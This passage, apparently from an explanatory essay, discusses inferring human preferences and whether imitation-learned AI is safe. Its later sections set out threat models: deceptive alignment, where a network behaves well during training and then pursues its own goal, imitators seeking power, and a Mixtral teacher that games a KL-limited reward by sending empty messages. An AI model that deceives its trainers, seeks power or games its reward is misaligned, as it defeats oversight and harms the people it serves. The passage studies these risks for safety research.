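Somebody also has to decide whether her caution is a preference to respect or a bias to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who asked people about a puzzle involving risky choices. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. We can't rely on people's own view of their rationality to make this decision if that view depends on which argument they heard last.

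### Averaging people who differ

So far there has been one person to copy, but most datasets contain many. Suppose half the drivers in a log avoid a parked lorry by steering 20 degrees to the left, and the other half steer 20 degrees to the right. If a clone trained with the squared loss outputs an angle a, its average loss is

$$\tfrac12(a+20)^2+\tfrac12(a-20)^2=a^2+400$$

This is lowest when a = 0, so the clone drives straight into the lorry. A clone that learns probabilities does better. It gives each direction a 50% chance and samples one, which copies one of the drivers at random. After the first swerve, the car's position helps keep the clone consistent, because the drivers who were already on the left kept going left.

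Averaging people's values can produce a result that nobody wants. If half a village wants a new road to pass to the north and half wants it to the south, the average route goes through the middle of the village. But averaging works well when people differ because of errors in estimating the same thing. If a hundred villagers estimate how much traffic the road will carry, their average will probably be better than most of the individual guesses. A designer therefore has to know whether people's answers differ because of mistakes or because of values before deciding whether to average those answers.

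Sampling avoids compromises that nobody wants, but it leaves the result to chance. If one doctor in twenty would refuse painkillers to patients with a history of addiction, a model trained to imitate all the doctors would refuse them to about one such patient in twenty, at random.

Sampling can also combine decisions from incompatible plans. Suppose half of a hospital's managers would close the emergency ward and buy more ambulances, while the other half would keep the ward and buy none. A system that copied a randomly chosen manager for each decision would close the ward and buy no ambulances a quarter of the time. It could avoid this by copying one manager for the whole plan, or by taking the first decision into account when making the second. The plan would then make sense, but the system would still have chosen at random between two views of what patients need.

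Reward models can also make strong disagreement look like indifference. If 60% of people strongly prefer option A and 40% strongly prefer option B, a single Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward about 0.4 higher than B's (log(0.6/0.4)). It would give the same result if everyone was nearly indifferent and chose A 60% of the time. A system that maximised this reward might give up A for a small benefit elsewhere, even though people cared a lot about the choice.

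We could tell strong disagreement from indifference by watching the same people repeatedly, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that most available data are short snapshots of many different people. If a candidate's support in the polls rises by 2 points, 2% of voters may have moved towards the candidate, or 6% may have moved towards and 4% away. Modelling each person separately would show who disagrees with whom, but we would still have to decide whether to settle the disagreement by a vote, a compromise or a rule that protects the minority.

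### Assuming that people are roughly rational

The most direct reply to the impossibility result is to make an assumption and see how well it works. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people who moved around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people were rational. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by a nearby reward, and half of them also made random slips. A program inferred the rewards from their behaviour. The researchers then calculated how much true reward an ideal planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

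| What the program assumed | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| People are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| People are rational apart from random slips | 79.7% |
| People are close to rational, with their biases learned from data | 86.4% |
| People choose as they did in other tasks where their rewards are known | 89.5% |
| People choose in the same way in every task, with nothing assumed about how | 2.6% |

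The version that assumed nothing about rationality inferred almost worthless rewards, as the impossibility result would lead us to expect, but it was the best at predicting behaviour. On new grids, it predicted 72.4% of a rational person's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from near-rationality. This is the clearest evidence that a method can predict what someone does without correctly inferring what they want.

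A wrong assumption about how rational a person is can be nearly as bad as no assumption. When the simulated person was rational apart from random slips, a program that assumed perfect rationality obtained 8.5% of the possible reward, while one that allowed for slips obtained 90.7%. These were simple tasks with invented biases, so we can't infer from them how well the method would work on real people.

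Knowing someone's bias can even make their values easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with a different reward in each of two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But an observer who didn't know the person was an optimist might conclude that they didn't mind falling in.

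Assuming that Bob is roughly rational is enough to rule out the interpretations in which he is anti-rational or has no preferences. The assumption works best where people are good at what they do. Christiano accepts that it may be enough for driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company, where nobody comes close to acting perfectly.

### Asking people what they want

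We could also ask Bob whether he wants to stop smoking. If he says yes, the addiction explanation becomes much more likely. His answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational Bob would say the opposite of what he meant. But the assumption that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want is much easier to accept than a full theory of how they choose.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) measured how much people's own explanations help. About 900 people each made 20 choices, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, some saw what a program had inferred from it, for example that they valued privacy, and could correct the inference. On the dilemmas, the corrections raised the accuracy of predictions about their other choices by 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the form of correction. On films, letting people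 choose how strongly they felt added 2.6 points, while letting them only accept or remove each inference added nothing.

However, people preferred the corrected descriptions of themselves in every version of the test, including the one where the corrections did not improve predictions of their choices. They may have described tastes they don't always act on, or they may have preferred a flattering picture of themselves. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it could check predictions only against more choices.

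The wording of a question can sway the answer here too, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of survey questions matters. As with judgements, a partial remedy is to give more weight to what people choose with more time and help, as Steinhardt and Evans describe. If Bob still decided to smoke after that, we would have a better reason to respect his choice. But somebody has to decide how much reflection is enough, and most everyday behaviour involves very little.

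### What language models know about people

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns a learner that has only the observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. A language model has also been trained on many descriptions of people wanting things, failing to get them and regretting what they did. Any current model would suggest that Bob might be addicted, and would give little weight to the possibility that he is anti-rational.

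Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether such knowledge helps to infer preferences. In their example, a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, but under a standard preference model, it is just as plausible that the student likes names near the start of the alphabet. The researchers asked a language model why someone might make each choice in their data, then condensed the reasons into ten themes, such as tradition and privacy for the moral dilemmas. A program that used only these themes predicted people's other choices more accurately than one that used ten random features of the text, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

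This is a substantial gain from only 20 choices per person, and it shows that language models can help rule out silly explanations. The result doesn't show that they can separate preferences from mistakes, because the program was again scored on how well it predicted choices. A program that attributed Bob's smoking to the fact that he "enjoys cigarettes" would score as well as one that attributed it to addiction, as long as both predicted that he would smoke.

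Language models can also be wrong about how people choose. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of GPT-4o and other models with a large set of human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people made. Such a model would tend to interpret a person's mistake as something the person wanted. Those models are now old, but newer ones still choose differently from people. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gave twelve models choices between standard and premium products. Like people, the models chose the premium product more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat. But they also gave less weight to price and more to quality, as a theory of human choice predicts, in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt analysed. This is weaker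 evidence than a test of predictions, since a model could predict people's choices well without choosing as they do.

A language model's knowledge also comes from writers with their own normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. Suppose a woman turns down a promotion to stay near her parents. One writer might describe her as afraid of change and another as loyal to her family. A language model can produce both descriptions, but if she asks it for career advice, it has to treat her decision as either a mistake to overcome or an expression of her values.

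## Whether an imitator of humans would be safe

An AI that did only what an ordinary person would do in its place might be safe even if nobody had worked out what people value. It would copy that person's lapses, but ordinary people don't wipe out humanity. In the debate about imitation, "safe" usually means only that a system doesn't cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. A safe system may still give bad advice or miss a deadline.

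### The argument from likeness

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano begins with a simple system he calls a "copycat". It predicts what its user would do in its situation, as if the user were operating it by remote control, and then does that. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It would not plot to take over the world unless its user would, and nobody has to list forbidden plots. Christiano came to think that this guarantee fails for machines whose abilities differ from ours, like the robot that could stack blocks only slowly.

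Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a narrower claim. Their argument has four premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who gained it would let humanity die out.
3. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell from one.
4. A sufficiently advanced imitation learner would be hard to tell from a human.

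Some researchers conclude that a learner trained to imitate humans would very probably not take control and cause extinction. They also think that anyone who disagrees needs an unusually careful argument, because training pushes the learner towards a safe target.

The first premise is true, but nobody has ever been able to take total control, so we can't tell from history who would do it if they could. One copy of a person, running at normal speed, would be no more able to take over than the original. But a company could run a million copies at a hundred times human speed, and nobody has ever had a workforce like that. The second premise is more secure, because extinction would kill the person's own family and friends. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect that an imitator wouldn't cause extinction than that it wouldn't impose tyranny, and its strength depends on who is copied.

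Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter discuss are to the fourth premise. They concern ways that training a system to imitate people could produce one that pursues its own goals.

### Copying someone who plans

People plan, so a good imitator has to reproduce the results of planning. In 2019 the AI researcher David Krueger argued that it might do this by learning a planning process that differs slightly from the human one. For example, an imitator might copy someone who raises money for a village hall. If the fundraiser plans a few months ahead but the imitator learns to plan with no limit on time or effort, the imitator would have a reason to acquire power and prevent interference, because these help with almost any goal.

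In Cohen and Hutter's version of the objection, the imitator might make this mistake because it prefers simple explanations, and "raise as much money as possible" is simpler than "raise money as this person would". They reply that the records contradict the simpler rule, because the fundraiser goes home at five, forgets to answer some letters and never tries to seize the local bank. A learner could still follow the human rule most of the time and maximise in the few situations where the records fit both rules, but this mixture would be more complicated than following the human rule throughout.

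This reply works well against a planner whose goals would affect its everyday behaviour, but less well against one that would act differently from people only when it had a rare opportunity. Human records contain few such opportunities and, as in the drift and wobble example, may contain none of the states in which the planner would differ. Simplicity makes the dangerous planner less likely, but the records can't rule it out.

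Being able to simulate planning isn't dangerous in itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that a system which can simulate a person reasoning about means and ends must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but point out that a plan has no effect unless something carries it out. If an imitator predicts what a novelist would write about a bank robbery, it may work out much of the robbery, but its output is still a chapter of a novel. The same applies to a story in which an AI conquers the world, and since a human author doesn't know how to do that, a faithful continuation wouldn't contain a plan that works.

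### Deciding what to think about

An older argument concerns how a system makes its predictions. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a superintelligence built only to answer questions would still need goals "in order to decide how to think", contrary to what its proponents believed. It would have to choose which information to gather, which methods to try and how to improve its own code. He thought that any process powerful enough to make those choices well would be dangerous.

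Cohen and Hutter apply this argument to imitators. Predicting a person accurately may require choosing where to direct attention, and those choices serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, so the part of the system that makes the choices might try to take control of the world to improve its predictions.

To illustrate their reply, suppose a program predicts the housing officer's decisions, and one part of it chooses which pages of a file to read. That part needs a model of what its choices do. In a simple model, reading page 3 changes only the prediction. In a richer model, it also changes what a computer on Earth does, which might affect people in other ways. Everything that has happened so far fits the simple model.

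Cohen and Hutter argue that even if a program needs a lot of information about Earth and its computers to predict people well, that information isn't enough for comparing its options. Comparing them requires predicting what would follow from choices the program doesn't make, and general facts about the planet don't specify how the program's own choices connect to it. The richer model has to add that connection, with no past evidence to support it.

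The reply is convincing for a system that learns from fixed records, because its choices never affect which records come next. It doesn't apply as well to the system Yudkowsky had in mind, which gathers information and rewrites its own code. A language model that runs a program and then reads the output is somewhere in between. It has evidence that its outputs affect its later inputs, but something would still have to make it optimize for more than its current prediction.

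### Behaving well only during training

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a different danger, which they called *deceptive alignment*. A neural network might come to contain a planner with its own goal. The planner would realise that training changes the network whenever its outputs are wrong, so it would give the right outputs until training ended, and then pursue its goal. Held-out tests could not reveal the problem, because the planner would pass them too. Hubinger and colleagues said only that this might happen. Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, but they also consider what its argument would imply for imitators.

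Their first reply is that the planner needs beliefs that imitation doesn't require. It has to believe that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its outputs affect its own parameters, and that it will still exist after training. A network can predict people well without acting on any of these beliefs.

They also argue that training would gradually remove the planner. A deceptive network has to give the answer a human would give, so part of it must predict that answer. During training, the planner only approves the prediction every time. The network would give the same outputs without it, so training would tend to reuse the planner's share of the network for something that improves predictions. The planner can't prevent this, because the only output that avoids correction is the human answer, which it already gives.

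A language model's training text includes many descriptions of how developers train neural networks, so the beliefs may be easier to acquire than the first reply suggests. The second reply depends on how thoroughly training removes unused abilities. Fine-tuning often makes language models worse at earlier tasks, which supports Cohen and Hutter, but the loss is usually partial. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the second reply also depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive. The reply is a reason to expect deceptive planners to be rare in pure imitators, but nobody has measured how rare they are.

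### What a small average error allows

So far we have assumed that the imitator is very good. A real one will make errors, and a low average error doesn't rule out a rare, disastrous act.

Suppose people never take some catastrophic action, while the imitator takes it with probability q at each decision and otherwise copies them perfectly. The logarithmic cloning loss then exceeds the best possible loss by

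$$-\log(1-q)\approx q$$

If q is one in a million, the difference is far too small for an ordinary held-out test to detect. The test data contain only human decisions, so the catastrophic action never appears in them. But a million copies each making a thousand decisions a day would take that action about a thousand times a day.

Compounding error makes the problem worse, because one odd action can put the imitator in a state where nobody has tested whether it acts like a human. So even if a system is hard to tell from a human when tested on records of human behaviour, it may not stay that way over years of making its own decisions.

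Still, taking over the world would require a long series of well-chosen actions, far more than an occasional error. If these errors were independent, two in a row would happen once in a trillion pairs of decisions. Imperfect imitation is more worrying when a single action can do irreversible harm, such as shutting down a power grid, or when something searches for the imitator's errors and combines them.

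### Asking when plausible models disagree

An imitator could avoid many of these errors by asking the person what to do whenever it is unsure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, develop a version of this idea with unusually broad guarantees. Unlike most theory about imitation, theirs doesn't assume that the task can start again after a failure, because a sales representative who offends a client can't reset the relationship. Their imitator has no separate training period and learns from the person for as long as it runs.

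It keeps a list of possible models of the person, each with a weight that reflects how well it has predicted the person's choices. At each decision it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and selects those it will take seriously. A model qualifies if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. A smaller α lets in more models.
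2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any selected model gives to the person taking that action.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and it uses the remainder to ask the person.

If M is the set of selected models and h is everything that has happened so far, then

$$P(a\mid h)=\min_{m\in M}P_m(a\mid h), \qquad \theta=1-\sum_a \min_{m\in M}P_m(a\mid h)$$

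where θ is the probability of asking. Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that the driver brakes, and another gives 80%. The imitator brakes with probability 80%, drives on with probability 10% and asks with probability 10%. If one model is certain that the driver would brake and the other is certain that the driver would not, it always asks.

As long as the true model of the person is among those selected, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the person would, so it never does anything the person would never do. This is close to the guarantee Christiano wanted from the copycat.

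Cohen and colleagues also prove that the questions become rarer. If w is the weight that the true model had at the start and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{3}\right]\;\le\;\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The sum covers the whole future, so it can be finite only if the probability of asking shrinks. The chance that the true model ever drops out of the selected set is at most α/w.

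These guarantees are numerically very weak. Suppose there are two actions, the true model starts with a weight of 1%, and α is 0.01%, which gives the true model at most a 1% chance of dropping out. The right-hand side is then about 5 × 10¹⁵. At ten decisions a second, the imitator could ask about every decision for 15 million years without violating the theorem. Another theorem bounds the chance of an outcome that would be very unlikely with the person in charge. With the same numbers, it guarantees nothing unless the person's chance of causing the outcome is below one in a number with tens of thousands of digits. It is therefore useful mainly for outcomes that the person would never cause.

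The imitator did much better in a small simulation. A travel agent chose restaurants for three clients, who left if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times, about 4% of its recommendations, and no client left.

The theory's most demanding assumption is that one of the models matches the demonstrator exactly. This was certain for the simulated agent, but no list of programs is likely to contain an exact model of a real person. If all the selected models share the same mistake, the imitator won't ask for help, as with ThriftyDAgger's networks. The designers also have to set α well below the starting weight of the correct model, which they can't identify. The theorem about unlikely outcomes assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it.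 Finally, a person has to remain available and answer in time, which a driver may not be able to do on a motorway.

### A penalty for departing from people

Cohen and Hutter restrict their argument to imitators. They think reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods could be very dangerous, because developers train them to be as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible. Developers train today's leading language models with reinforcement learning after imitation, so the argument doesn't cover those models. For example, if an AI learned a game from people who never attack their teammates, and then practised for points in a version where attacking them earns points, it would probably start to attack its teammates.

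Developers often try to keep some of the safety of imitation by penalising the system for moving away from the imitator it started as. The usual penalty is the same KL divergence that on-policy distillation minimises, with the imitator in place of the teacher. If an outcome has a 1% chance under the imitator, making it certain requires a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 *nats* (the unit when using natural logarithms). A limit of 10 nats lets the system always do something that the imitator would do once in about 22,000 attempts.

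If the penalty measured divergence from the person's actual policy, any finite limit would rule out everything the person would never do. But developers have only an imitation of the person, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how much difference this makes. Suppose the person never lies to a client, but the imitator lies 1% of the time. Cloning minimises divergence in the opposite direction from the penalty, averaging over the person's actions, and by that measure the imitator is only 0.01 nats from the person. A new system that also lies 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator, but infinite divergence from the person. Even a system that lies every time has a divergence of about 4.6 nats from the imitator, so a penalty limit above that would allow it.

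In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator can't know what the person would do, so it should give some probability to many actions that the person would in fact never take. Reinforcement learning can then find the ones that earn the most reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. The proof has three main steps:

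1. Take any program that models the person. We can write a second program that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, such as the arrival of a message dated 2031, and maximises reward from then on.
2. The second program needs some extra code, perhaps 30 bits, to describe the event and the reward. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2⁻³⁰ times that of the original. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio.
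3. After the event, the imitator must therefore give a probability of at least about 2⁻³⁰ to the person behaving like a reward maximiser. A system that switches to that behaviour pays at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats. It pays this once, whether the behaviour lasts for an hour or a century.

More data about the person helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. In practice, a developer therefore could not make a loose limit safe by collecting more demonstrations.

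### A teacher who says nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher talking to a student. The original Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator. The teacher earned up to 1 point for each of the student's replies, based on another program's rating of how positive the reply was. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The researchers limited how far the teacher could depart from the imitator by setting a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, which was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

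With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student sent empty replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point, and short exchanges left room for more of them. The teacher even switched from double to single line spacing to fit more in. It used most of its budget on the first few replies, because once a conversation has gone silent, the imitator predicts more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher managed to keep the conversation silent only part of the time.

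Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the teacher stayed close to the imitator's behaviour but moved much further from human behaviour. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo picked the original model's teaching over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time, and over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

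The penalty per token can also be misleading. When conversations were longer and the total budget stayed the same, the average penalty per token fell, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. Developers who set a limit per token could therefore allow a large and permanent change in behaviour without noticing.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find a simple behaviour to which the imitator assigns low probability, and make it the norm with little penalty. It doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theorem would generally lead us to expect behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, but silence is simple for other reasons. The teacher was also useless and rather rude, but did no other harm.

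A different distance measure would not solve the problem. A 1% limit on *total variation*, which measures how much probability moves between actions, would let the system take the most rewarding action 1% of the time even if the person never did. Cohen and colleagues recommend keeping the KL penalty but measuring it from the cautious imitator that asks for help. As long as the true model is among those selected, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a system within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person.

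Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Several separately trained networks could replace the list of models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same possibility. The penalty would also limit performance, because it would be high for any plan that no human would ever think of, even a good one.

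### An imitator that stops learning

Developers would have less reason to add reinforcement learning if a pure imitator could do everything a person can. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that it can't, because people keep learning. A 15-year-old who spends twenty years in a field may become one of its leading experts, and no set of notes would have the same effect. Developers usually freeze an imitator's parameters when training ends, so a fixed network has to copy a person whose brain keeps changing.

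Byrnes illustrates this with a program that learns to play an Atari game by trial and error over a million rounds. A second network observes the whole process and learns to predict the program's next move. He expects this network to copy the program well at any skill level it has seen. But he doesn't expect it to continue the improvement, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the program's parameters without changing any of its own. An ideal learner that could search through all possible programs could do this, but real networks can't search so widely.

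Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics that the training data cover, but not Joe spending years building a field that nobody has written about.

Some readers of the essay disagreed, arguing that a language model can write down an idea, read it back and build on it, so its growing text might serve the same purpose as changing its parameters. Byrnes replied by proposing a test in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given the textbooks and asked to extend the subject. He predicts that it would fail, because each concept makes sense only to a reader who has absorbed the earlier ones, and the model starts afresh with every token. Nobody has run this test. Current models' successes don't settle the disagreement, because reinforcement learning contributed to them.

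This objection is about the usefulness of imitators, but it also affects the case for their safety. If a pure imitator falls behind, developers will want to add a way for it to learn from its own experience. The result would no longer be a pure imitator, and its initial resemblance to people would be weaker evidence about what it later became. The imitator that asks for help avoids part of this problem because it keeps learning from the person's answers. It would pick up whatever the person learned, but only afterwards.

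### Copying a person who has AI help

Christiano also suggested making imitators more capable by giving the person better tools before copying them. For example, a person may be bad at controlling a robot arm joint by joint. If one AI handles the basic movements, the person can concentrate on what the arm should do, and a second AI can learn from what the person and the first AI do together. The second AI can then help a person demonstrate something harder.

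This would also ease Byrnes's problem, because people would keep learning between rounds and each new imitator would start from what they knew by then. Progress would still be limited by how fast the people could learn, even with help.

The argument from likeness becomes weaker with each round. It relies on thousands of years of evidence about what people do, and there is no such evidence about people working with advanced AI. An imitator of a person working with an AI assistant would copy the assistant's faults as well as the person's, including the effects of persuasive but wrong advice the person followed.

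Copying errors could also build up. If each round preserved 99% of whatever made the original person trustworthy, twenty rounds would preserve about 82%. People could correct some of the loss by checking each new imitator before using it as an assistant, but checking would get harder as the imitators became better than the people checking their work.
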